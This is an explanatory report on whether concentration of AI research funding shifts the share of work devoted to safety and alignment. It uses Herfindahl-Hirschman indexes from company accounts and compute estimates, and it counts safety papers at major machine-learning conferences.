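# How concentration of AI research spending shapes the share devoted to safety and alignment

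## What the question is and what an answer needs

Some artificial intelligence (AI) research makes AI systems more capable, and some makes them behave as people intend. A few companies pay for most of the research on the most capable models, known as frontier models. Outside those companies, much of the grant money acknowledged in safety papers comes from one charitable funder. The question is whether having so few funders shifts AI research towards capability or safety.

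Economists approach questions like this with the theory of directed technical change, which explains how profits, prices and past research determine which technologies people improve. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, traces the theory back to John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when an input such as labour is expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Most of the evidence comes from older industries, such as drugs and energy, and there is less data on AI.

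### One company's budget

Suppose a company employs 200 researchers and owns 20,000 of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Its managers are deciding how to divide these people and chips next year between training a stronger model and improving oversight of the model customers already use. Better oversight could include tools that flag dangerous answers, or tests that still work when the model can tell it is being tested. The managers assign 20 researchers and 600 chips to oversight and the rest to the stronger model.

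Training the stronger model is capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things better or more cheaply. The oversight work is safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended or to detect, limit or oversee harmful behaviour. Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make systems pursue the goals people intend.

Researchers divide safety research in different ways. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) splits it into robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting hazards, including hidden functions in a model), alignment, and systemic safety, which covers wider risks such as malicious use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides it by stage into assessing risk,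 building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and preparing society for failures (resilience). It leaves out AI policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The 2025 edition had only three areas, and the 2026 edition made resilience a separate one because misuse and malfunctions were growing. An analyst who used the old categories for one year's count and the new ones for the next could report a surge in safety research even if researchers were doing the same work.

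Some work also counts as both safety and capabilities research. Companies train models on human feedback partly to make them behave better, but users prefer smarter models, so the same training can make a model more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want researchers to report how a method affects capabilities as well as safety, and to improve the balance between the two. That balance describes the effects of research on a model and doesn't measure spending.

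The measure for spending is the safety share, which is safety research divided by all AI research. The imaginary company's safety share is 10 per cent measured by staff and 3 per cent measured by chips. Both figures are correct, so a critic could quote the lower one and the company the higher. A safety share means little without its unit, which may be papers, money, staff, computing power or patents.

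### Why the company may choose differently from society

The managers will look at what each project earns. A stronger model brings in revenue, and how much of it is profit depends on the markup, which is the difference between the price and the cost of one more unit, divided by that cost. If a batch of queries costs the company $1 to answer and the customer pays $1.50, the markup is 50 per cent.

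Companies also earn something from oversight, since customers avoid a model that embarrasses them. But part of the benefit goes to people who never bought anything. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the ones making the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a market failure, because many potential harms from AI fall on third parties and companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

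An innovation's appropriability is the fraction of its social value that the innovator can keep. Suppose an oversight tool costs $30 million and prevents $100 million of harm, of which the company itself would have borne $20 million. Its appropriability is 20 per cent. A capability upgrade also costs $30 million, but it is worth $80 million to society and brings the company $40 million, so its appropriability is 50 per cent. After costs, society would gain $70 million from the tool and $50 million from the upgrade. A company that cares only about profit would still build the upgrade, because it would make $10 million on the upgrade and lose $10 million on the tool.

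Both fractions in the example, 20 and 50 per cent, are high by historical standards. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in postwar non-farm businesses captured about 2.2 per cent of the total surplus from innovation, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Nearly all innovators keep little of the value they create, and that holds back research of every kind. A budget tilts away from safety because of the gap between the two fractions, not simply because safety researchers' employers keep little of the value.

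### Putting a number on concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few organisations account for most research spending. The usual yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which American antitrust authorities use when they judge mergers. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where s₁ is the first organisation's share in per cent, s₂ the second's, and so on. Take three firms that spend $500 million, $300 million and $200 million on AI research. Their shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Squaring gives large spenders extra weight: the biggest firm does half the spending but contributes about two-thirds of the index. If the two smaller firms merged, the HHI would rise to 5,000. One spender alone gives 10,000, and a crowd of tiny ones gives a figure near zero. For *n* equal spenders the index is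 10,000 divided by *n*, which helps with intuition: 3,800 is about what 2.6 equal firms would produce.

The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* puts moderate concentration between 1,000 and 1,800 points and high concentration above 1,800. These thresholds are meant for product markets, and under the department's *Guideline 1*, officials calculate the index from firms' shares of the products sold in a relevant market. Applying the index to research budgets is an adaptation, and the 1,800 threshold has no settled meaning there.

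The HHI also depends heavily on which organisations are counted. Suppose the three firms account for only 60 per cent of all AI research spending, and forty small laboratories account for 1 per cent each. The firms' shares become 30, 18 and 12 per cent, and the HHI drops to 900 + 324 + 144 + 40 = 1,408. The field now counts as moderately rather than highly concentrated, even though the three firms' budgets are unchanged.

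### The amount of safety research and the share

People who ask whether concentration is good for safety research may mean the amount spent on it or its share of AI research spending, and the two can move in opposite directions. The invented figures below compare ten equal companies with two equal companies whose combined budget is either larger or smaller.

| Case | HHI | All AI research | Safety research | Safety share (money) |
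|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten companies | 1,000 | $1,000 million | $50 million | 5% |
| Two companies, larger budgets | 5,000 | $3,000 million | $90 million | 3% |
| Two companies, smaller budgets | 5,000 | $600 million | $42 million | 7% |

With larger budgets, total spending triples while safety's share falls from 5 per cent to 3, so spending on safety research grows by 80 per cent (3 × 3/5 = 1.8). With smaller budgets, safety research loses $8 million while its share rises. Both advocates and opponents of concentration could cite either comparison.

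There is reason to expect concentration to change total research spending. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a study of the market for large, adaptable AI models, Vipra and Korinek (2023) point out that a few companies with monopoly profits would have more to spend than many companies with thin profits. They worry that this could speed up progress in AI capabilities.

Acemoglu draws the same distinction for research in general. He writes that economists have long accepted that markets may produce too little research overall, but many still trust the market to divide it well. He disputes the second belief. His model holds the total number of scientists fixed, so every scientist who joins one technology leaves the other, and the number working on a technology must move together with its share of the total. The same is true of the company with 200 researchers within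 a single year's plan. Over several years, companies hire people and buy chips, so a model with a fixed total is useful only for the question about the share.

Casper and colleagues write that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, which could be true even if safety spending were at a record high. Whether the amount or the share matters more depends on how the need for safety work grows. If a good monitoring tool costs the same however capable the model is, the amount is what matters. If every new ability brings new ways to fail, safety work has to keep pace with capabilities, and the share is more informative. Vipra and Korinek lean towards the second view, arguing that a model that performs more tasks has more ways to malfunction. Nobody knows the exact relation, so an answer should give both the amount and the share.

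### Concentration among whom?

The word "concentration" covers three separate facts about AI, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

Concentration among the companies that fund AI research as a whole determines how many management teams divide up the money and chips. The field's safety share is the average of these companies' shares, weighted by their spending, so it can change even when no company changes its own share. If one company devotes 10 per cent of its $100 million budget to safety and another devotes 2 per cent of its own $100 million, their combined safety share is 6 per cent. If the second company's budget then grows to $300 million and both companies keep the same percentages, the combined share falls to 4 per cent.

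Outside funders support safety research through grants, mostly to universities and non-profit groups. The acknowledgements in Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper take a typical form, listing fellowships from the National Science Foundation, an American government agency, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder. If one foundation supplies most such grants, its staff have great influence over which safety problems outsiders study. Such concentration could greatly affect the content of safety research but barely change the share of AI research spending devoted to safety, if grants are small compared with company budgets.

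Concentration in the product market concerns sales, and it affects markups and how easily a dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere. It need not match concentration in research spending, since three companies could do nearly all the research and still undercut one another's prices. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, describe fierce competition among the leading AI firms alongside economies of scale that may push the market towards fewer of them.

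The answer can even differ between layers of the same market. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Competition among the agencies generally pushes them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the provider may invest too little because it does not collect the full benefit. (The model leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the ones that worry many safety researchers most.)

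### Two rival expectations

Dominant firms might neglect safety because no rival, customer or regulator can discipline them. They might instead do more safety research because rivals press them less and they bear more of the harm their products cause.

Vipra and Korinek see ways that concentration could hurt safety and ways that it could help. They note that companies have less reason to invest in quality when customers cannot easily leave, and that large firms may capture their regulators. But they also note that competitive pressure may lead developers to skimp on safety research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one.

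*Beyond Monoliths* (2025), a paper in favour of combining many specialised models, is on the pessimistic side. It argues that winner-takes-most markets weaken the incentive to do in-depth safety research. But this argument concerns the race for dominance and leaves open how a company would behave once it had won and no longer feared being overtaken, which is the situation the optimists have in mind.

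The optimistic case, that concentration encourages spending on safety, holds only for harm that comes back to the seller as lost business or legal liability. If a scandal drove customers away from AI products altogether, a company with 80 per cent of sales would bear most of the loss and a company with 10 per cent would bear little of it, so the larger one has more reason to prevent the scandal. But harm to bystanders who cannot sue remains an externality even for a monopolist.

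Both expectations also assume that companies seek profit, a description the companies themselves would dispute. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the AI developer filed to sell shares to the public, describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against a stated public benefit. Vipra and Korinek doubt that such aims survive commercial pressure intact. If they do, the effect of concentration depends partly on which company becomes dominant, and an HHI does not identify that company.

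### The order of work

The first step has to be measuring how concentrated the spending is and how large the safety share is in each unit for which data exist. The next is to use models to work out the conditions under which fewer decision-makers would raise or lower that share, and then look for those conditions. AI research can then be compared with drug and energy research, which have long records and include work whose benefits go largely to people other than those who pay for it. Even a good match would not establish cause. Rising chip prices, for example, could both drive small companies out and lead the survivors to cut safety work, so the two trends would move together without one producing the other. The last step is therefore to find cases in which concentration or funding changed for some outside reason and see what happened to the research afterwards.

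## Measuring how concentrated AI research spending is

Calculating a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for AI research requires comparable spending figures from every organisation that does it. No public record provides them all. Company accounts come closest, but only a few AI developers publish accounts separate from a parent company's. Estimates of computing power cover more developers, but they include computing used for work other than research. Government budgets and counts of models give a rougher indication.

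### What company accounts show

According to leaked financials reported by the technology site TechSpot, OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024. Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses* lists research as the largest expense, ahead of cost of revenue at $7.5 billion and sales and marketing at $5.73 billion. In *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, Garfinkle (2026) reserves judgement until the company publishes its own figures.

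Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, derives from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on running models for customers in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. The $4.1 billion is not directly comparable with OpenAI's $19.18 billion, because OpenAI's figure covers everything it charges to research, including salaries, while Anthropic's covers only computing. Anthropic's other $2.9 billion includes researchers' pay along with sales and administration. OpenAI probably spent between 2.7 and 4.7 times as much on research as Anthropic, where the lower ratio counts all of that $2.9 billion as research and the higher counts none of it.

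Anthropic's registration statement gives firmer numbers for 2026. Its computing and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion in the same period of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent at least $4.4 billion on research computing in those six months, more than in all of 2025. Its total computing expense then rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

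The largest gap in the accounts is AI research spending at Google and Meta. Both house their AI labs inside much bigger businesses, and the research spending reported for the whole group covers far more than AI.

### Figures that look like research spending

Capital spending is the easiest thing to mistake for research spending, partly because the numbers are so large. Epoch AI expects the industry's capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026 (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). That money buys equipment that lasts for years, much of which serves customers or selects posts for social media feeds. Long-term contracts cause similar confusion. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Comparing this multi-year total with OpenAI's research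 expense for 2025 would wrongly suggest that Anthropic outspends OpenAI thirty to one.

Inference, which means running a trained model to answer customers' queries, isn't research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. OpenAI's total computing bill for 2025 would therefore overstate its research computing by a factor of about two. It would also overstate the growth in research computing since 2024, because inference's share rose.

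Investments between partners can lead analysts to count the same money twice. Amazon and Google, for example, have both invested in Anthropic and are also its largest suppliers of computing (Long Yue, 2026, *The Arms Race Before the IPO*, in Chinese). Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in an AI developer, which spends it renting that company's chips for experiments. An analyst who adds the investment to the developer's research expense reports $2 billion for $1 billion of research. Adding what the cloud company paid for the chips inflates the total further. Analysts can avoid this by counting the money once, under the organisation that decides which experiments to run. By that rule, the $10.59 billion of research money that OpenAI paid to Microsoft in 2025 counts only as OpenAI's spending.

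Companies also account for revenue and computing costs differently. When a cloud partner sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic books all the revenue and pays for the computing. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20 per cent of the revenue from such sales and paid for none of the computing. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the choice of method could change estimates of the two companies' computing power by 10 to 25 per cent.

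### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI converts different chips into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, by comparing how many basic operations each can do per second with the figure for Nvidia's H100 chip. In this unit, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, Epoch AI calculates. Google alone holds around 25 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

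Those two percentages set a minimum for the HHI of ownership. Google contributes 25² = 625. The other four companies hold 46 per cent between them and contribute least if their shares are equal, which gives 4 × 11.5² = 529. The index is therefore at least 1,154, which counts as moderately concentrated by the Justice Department's thresholds for product markets.

Chip owners don't necessarily choose the research, though. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Ownership figures are useful for studying who could cut off a laboratory's computing, but figures on who uses the chips are better for studying who decides how to divide research between safety and capabilities.

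### Notable models and public budgets

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024 came from industry, up from 60 per cent the year before. Epoch AI compiles the underlying list, choosing models for such things as advancing the state of the art or attracting many users. The figure is good evidence that universities now build few leading models. It is poor evidence of concentration, because ninety companies with one model each would produce the same percentage as one company with ninety. It also gives a cheap model the same weight as one that cost a billion dollars. (Whose papers other researchers cite is a separate matter, and universities do much better there.)

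Public budgets are small by comparison. Stanford's 2024 AI Index put AI research spending by American civilian agencies at about $1.8 billion in the 2023 fiscal year, less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research in 2025. The public figure is older and excludes defence and other countries. Anyone adding public money to an HHI must decide whether to count an agency as one spender or its grant-holders as hundreds. The agency sets the budget and the broad topics, but university teams usually propose the projects, so either choice is defensible if the analyst states it.

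### An index for five laboratories

Comparable figures for research expenses are not available for Google and Meta, so the best available basis for a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power that five frontier developers used in December 2025. SpaceXAI was called xAI when SpaceX acquired it.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
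| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4 | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8 | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4 | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3 | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0 | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100 | 2,219 |

The HHI of 2,219 is what about 4.5 equal developers would produce. Reading it as a measure of research spending takes several assumptions:

- Research takes the same fraction of computing at each developer. The fraction then cancels out, and nobody needs to know what it is.
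- A unit of computing costs every developer the same.
- Spending on staff is proportional to computing.
- Computing power in one month represents the year.
- These five developers are the whole field.

The first assumption is false but has little effect on the index. Anthropic spent about 60 per cent of its computing money on research in 2025 ($4.1 billion of $6.8 billion). If the other four companies each spent 50 per cent, the index would be 2,210. Meta and SpaceXAI might devote a larger share to research because they have fewer paying customers for their models. If those two each spent 80 per cent, the index would be 2,063.

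The assumption about prices is doubtful too. Anthropic's computing power was 68 per cent of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, but its cloud bill for the year was about 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers several explanations, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year. Scaling Anthropic down to 42 per cent of OpenAI's level raises the index to 2,318. The estimates are also uncertain, most of all for Google DeepMind, whose 90 per cent range runs from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million units. Using the top of that range gives an index of 2,449, and using the bottom happens to give 2,219 again.

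All these results are above 1,800, the threshold for high concentration, but any result based on five developers would be. The lowest possible score for five developers is 2,000, when all five spend equally.

### Moving the boundary

The next table assumes that the same five use half their computing, about 3.06 million units, for research. It also includes invented amounts for other researchers, because good figures are lacking. For example, Epoch AI's estimates for Chinese companies leave out smuggled chips, and those companies can also rent computing abroad.

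| Who counts | Research computing (million H100-equivalents) | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| The five developers | 3.06 | 2,219 |
| Plus five Chinese developers with 0.2 million each | 4.06 | 1,382 |
| Plus 1.5 million spread thinly over universities, public institutes and small companies | 5.56 | 737 |

The five developers and their budgets are the same in all three rows, but the field is highly concentrated in the first row, moderately concentrated in the second and unconcentrated in the third. The figure also depends on how computing is divided among the newcomers. If a single Chinese developer had the whole million units, the figure in the second row would be 1,867.

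The widest boundary includes every AI chip in operation, whatever its use. Epoch AI's central estimate is 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which the five used 38 per cent. Their contribution to the index falls to 0.383² × 2,219, or about 325. That number is nearly useless for measuring how concentrated research is, since much of the remaining computing runs other systems, such as advertising, but people cite global chip totals to argue that AI is not concentrated.

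The boundary should fit the decision at stake. A regulator worried about the most capable models has reason to use a narrow boundary, because a university's small experiments don't substitute for choices made at OpenAI. A funder asking who studies AI should use a wide one. Each should keep its boundary fixed when making comparisons over time.

Concentration may have risen in 2026, because Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 units. Moving those units from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December figures, with nothing else changed, raises the index from 2,219 to 2,359. Epoch AI also gives a deliberately simple projection in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing, grow a third faster than the total, and reach about 80 per cent within five years. If the two companies had equal shares, their contribution to a worldwide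 index would rise from 200 to 3,200. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last, since the two companies would by then be limited by how fast the world makes chips.

### Why so few organisations can spend so much

Developing a model costs the same whether ten people use it or a hundred million. R&D World reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, called training "a really big upfront cost". If research costs *F*, serving one customer costs *c* and there are *q* customers, the average cost per customer is *F*/*q* + *c*. If a model costs $2 billion to develop and $40 a year per customer to run, the average cost in the first year is $60 with 100 million customers and $240 with 10 million. The smaller company must charge more for the same product or do less research. Saving money on the final training run would not solve this problem, because most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024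 went on experiments and other research rather than final runs.

Much safety research avoids this cost because researchers can test a finished model through its public interface or study a small model that anyone can download. But researchers who want to change how the largest models learn need either a frontier developer's budget or its cooperation.

Chips are scarce as well as expensive. Rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, which would protect it from part of the increase, while a university team renting by the hour would pay all of it. For safety researchers outside the companies, the shortage hardly affects theoretical work but can rule out projects that require training many large models.

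A shortage of talent probably limits safety research more than anything else. In 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages. Many of the people who can improve a frontier model could also work on making one safe, so offers like these raise what employers must pay for safety researchers, even employers that need few chips.

Financing from cloud companies adds to the largest developers' advantage. According to Long Yue, Amazon and Google are to supply Anthropic with 11 gigawatts of capacity, at a cost of more than $300 billion over roughly a decade. OpenAI paid its backer Microsoft about $17.2 billion in 2025, half of OpenAI's total costs. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. But Anthropic has famous products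 and huge revenue, and a newcomer could find it much harder to raise money.

A cloud company that invests in a developer can expect to get some of the money back when the developer rents computing from it. This favours research that uses a lot of computing, whatever its purpose. Safety teams inside the big developers can benefit if managers give them chips. An independent group that spends mainly on salaries would return little of a cloud company's investment as rent, and usually depends on grants.

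## Counting safety papers, and deciding what counts as one

Papers are the easiest unit for measuring the safety share because they are public and don't require access to company accounts. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a count posted on the forum LessWrong, found 2,328 safety papers among 55,794 at three leading machine-learning conferences, or 4.2 per cent. Researchers at Georgetown University had earlier estimated the share at about 2 per cent for 2017 to 2022. Before concluding that the share has doubled, an analyst needs to know how each team chose its papers, defined safety, sorted the papers and checked for mistakes.

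### Choosing the papers

The LessWrong count covers every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A conference's list of accepted papers provides both the safety papers and the total needed to calculate their share. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 safety papers and collected about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. The language model Claude then picked out and read the ones about safety. The resulting database of nearly 4,000 papers is useful for finding work on a topic, but it has no matching total for capabilities research, so it can't be used to calculate safety's share.

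Many researchers also post preprints, papers that have not been peer reviewed. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, left preprints out of their study of twelve conferences, partly because the same work often appears at a conference later and would be counted twice.

Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) searches much more widely. It merges five databases into a collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles on all subjects, including preprints, and uses software to remove duplicates. Classifiers then identify the articles about AI and, among those, the ones about AI safety.

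### Writing the definition

The LessWrong researchers put each paper into exactly one of four classes: AI safety, meaning the safety of frontier systems and the risk that models pursue unintended goals; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used very similar classes for 69,290 papers at ten conferences. Silva wanted to know which harms safety research covers, and deliberately adopted the narrow definition of safety behind frontier companies' own safety policies.

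ETO deliberately defines safety research broadly, as work on making AI systems do their job in real-world conditions with minimal harmful side effects. An earlier brief from CSET, the Georgetown centre that houses ETO, covered only robustness, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and reward learning (having a model learn what its goal should be). The table shows where four kinds of paper would go under the broad definition and the narrow one.

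| Subject of the paper | ETO | Silva |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that get dangerous answers out of a chatbot | Safety | Safety |
| An image classifier that fails on blurry pictures | Safety | Reliability |
| Unwanted bias in software that screens job applicants | Safety | Ethics |
| Training a model without exposing private data | Usually not safety | Ethics |

Either definition can be reasonable, depending on the question. A regulator of self-driving cars has good reason to use the broad one, because it includes work on whether image classifiers can handle blurry pictures. The narrow one fits better when studying how a few frontier companies affect AI research, since those companies' choices have little to do with image classifiers. An analyst should choose the definition before seeing the results.

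### Sorting the papers and checking for mistakes

Keyword searches work badly for counting safety papers because, as Silva points out, "alignment" can refer to a model's values or to lining up two images. The LessWrong researchers instead used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify each paper from its title and abstract. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to the paper.

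According to ETO's *Documentation*, 73.1 per cent of the papers its classifier labels as safety really are about safety (its precision), and the classifier finds 79.8 per cent of all real safety papers (its recall). Multiplying a count by precision and dividing by recall corrects for both kinds of error. The errors nearly cancel, so ETO's count of 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022 would fall only to about 27,500 (30,000 × 0.731 / 0.798).

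That correction probably assumes too high a precision, because precision falls when safety papers are rarer. Suppose a classifier finds 80 per cent of safety papers and wrongly labels 1 per cent of other papers as safety. In a test set of 500 safety papers and 500 others, it labels 400 correctly as safety and 5 wrongly, for a precision of 99 per cent. Among 1,000 ordinary AI papers, of which 20 concern safety, it finds 16 and wrongly adds about 10. Precision drops to about 62 per cent, and the analyst reports a safety share of 2.6 per cent instead of the true 2 per cent. ETO took some of its test articles from safety-relevant conferences and workshops, so its classifier may do worse on AI research at large.

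People also disagree about these labels. When ETO had a second set of researchers label 256 articles independently, their labels matched the first set 75 per cent of the time, so a classifier trained on such labels can't settle which articles count as safety research.

Silva checked the labels by running a second language model. The two models agreed on 98 per cent of papers about whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research at all. They agreed on 85 per cent of the kept papers about whether safety or ethics was a main goal or only a side note. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by luck:

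κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa for the question about main goals was only 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72 per cent agreement. The count of safety papers depends heavily on this question. Silva's first pass kept 3,172 safety papers (4.6 per cent of the total), and the second confirmed 2,182 of them (3.1 per cent of the total).

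The LessWrong researchers published their classifier's reasoning for each safety paper, so checking a sample for false alarms is easy. Looking for missed papers takes more work. If 1 per cent of the 53,466 papers in the other classes were about safety, the count would be short by 535, nearly a quarter of the published total, but a checker who read 200 of the rejected papers would expect to find only two.

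### The rise since 2019

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The LessWrong researchers describe the rise as roughly 25-fold, which is correct but depends on a count of just nine papers in 2019. If the classifier missed three papers that year, the rise would be 19-fold. The increase since 2022, from 1.0 to 8.3 per cent, is more reliable.

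The figure for 2026 leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. If NeurIPS accepts 6,000 papers and its safety share only matches the combined 2025 figure of 6.1 per cent, the share for all of 2026 would be 7.6 per cent, still well above 2025.

Silva's results are close, at 0.5 per cent in 2020, 1.5 in 2023, 4.0 in 2024 and 6.4 in 2025. This agreement offers some reassurance, but the two studies could easily share mistakes because both cover ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, both use DeepSeek models, and their definitions are nearly the same.

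### Why Georgetown found 2 per cent

*The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown's ETO, puts the safety share at about 2 per cent for 2017 to 2022, a period that ends just before the steep part of the rise. The conference count for 2019 to 2022 has 114 safety papers out of 16,042, or 0.7 per cent, which is lower than the share in ETO's much larger collection over nearly the same years.

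Two changes therefore account for the gap between 2 and 4.2 per cent. Switching to the conferences' papers and the narrower definition lowers the share from 2 per cent to 0.7. Adding the years 2023 to 2026 then raises it to 4.2, an increase of 3.5 percentage points, which is more than the whole 2.2-point gap.

Later Georgetown data support this. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* again put the share at about 2 per cent, for 2018 to 2023. For 2019 to 2024, ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 21 per cent of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly a tenth of AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles in all, of which safety would be a little under 3 per cent. The conference share for the same six years is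 1.9 per cent.

Separating the effect of the definition from the effect of the collection is harder. Roytburg and Miller use a broad definition, and of 1,882 papers they had classed as safety, Silva's first pass put only 27.3 per cent in the safety class. Most of the rest went to reliability or general machine learning. But that percentage can't be used to convert one count into the other, because Silva also counted many papers that Roytburg and Miller's filters had left out.

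The safety share also depends heavily on which papers are counted. Semafor, a news site, reported from the Georgetown data that safety made up 5 per cent of AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, and 1 per cent of those by Chinese authors. Both figures are based on the same definition and classifier. Georgetown's collection also includes a huge number of papers that apply AI to medicine and other fields, which probably lowers its safety share.

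An analyst could separate the effect of looking only at the three conferences from the effect of narrowing the definition by applying ETO's AI safety labels to those conferences alone. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the labels are available for OpenAlex, a large open database of research. If the share for 2019 to 2022 were, for example, 3 per cent, then moving to the conferences would have raised the share from 2 to 3 per cent, and narrowing the definition would have cut it from 3 to 0.7 per cent.

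### What the papers study and what conferences miss

Interpretability is the largest subject in the LessWrong count, with 657 papers. Alignment training, which tries to give a model the intended goals and habits, has 457. Another 298 papers deal with adversarial robustness (resisting attacks) and 286 with red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). These four subjects make up nearly three-quarters of the total. Control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it, has nine papers in eight years. Five papers cover model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the result.

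The count of nine papers is less alarming than it looks because control researchers don't publish everything at conferences. The LessWrong researchers warn that much safety work appears only in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. A review by Arb Research covers blog posts but leaves out private documents, and Arb acknowledges that the review mostly catches work on problems that already suit a paper.

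If safety researchers skip conferences more often than capabilities researchers do, the true safety share is higher than the published one. Secrecy could push the published share above the true one. Semafor reported in 2024 that big technology companies were publishing fewer papers and keeping most breakthroughs to themselves. Suppose researchers write 100 papers, five of them on safety, and companies start to withhold 20 of the capabilities papers. The published safety share rises from 5 per cent to 6.25 per cent, although nobody has done more safety research. Secrecy can't explain most of the rise since 2019, because the number of safety papers grew more than a hundredfold. It could still distort year-to-year comparisons, especially if companies and universities differ in what they publish.

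### Work that serves both aims

Training on human feedback is the hardest case to classify because it can improve a model's behaviour and its ability at once. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly.

Safety researchers usually count work on human feedback as safety research. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) lists it under teaching models human-aligned objectives, and *The Guardrail*, a website that tracks new safety papers, makes it one of its ten categories. Silva counts a paper in full if safety is at least equal to its other goals. Under ETO's guidelines, a paper is less likely to count if it presents better benchmark scores as its main achievement. A paper on human feedback could therefore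 count under one rule but not the other.

A count based on abstracts measures what authors say they are trying to do. Judging whether their work makes models safer, or merely better, requires looking at the results.

### The safetywashing study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) measure anything other than general ability. The title of their paper, *Safetywashing*, refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

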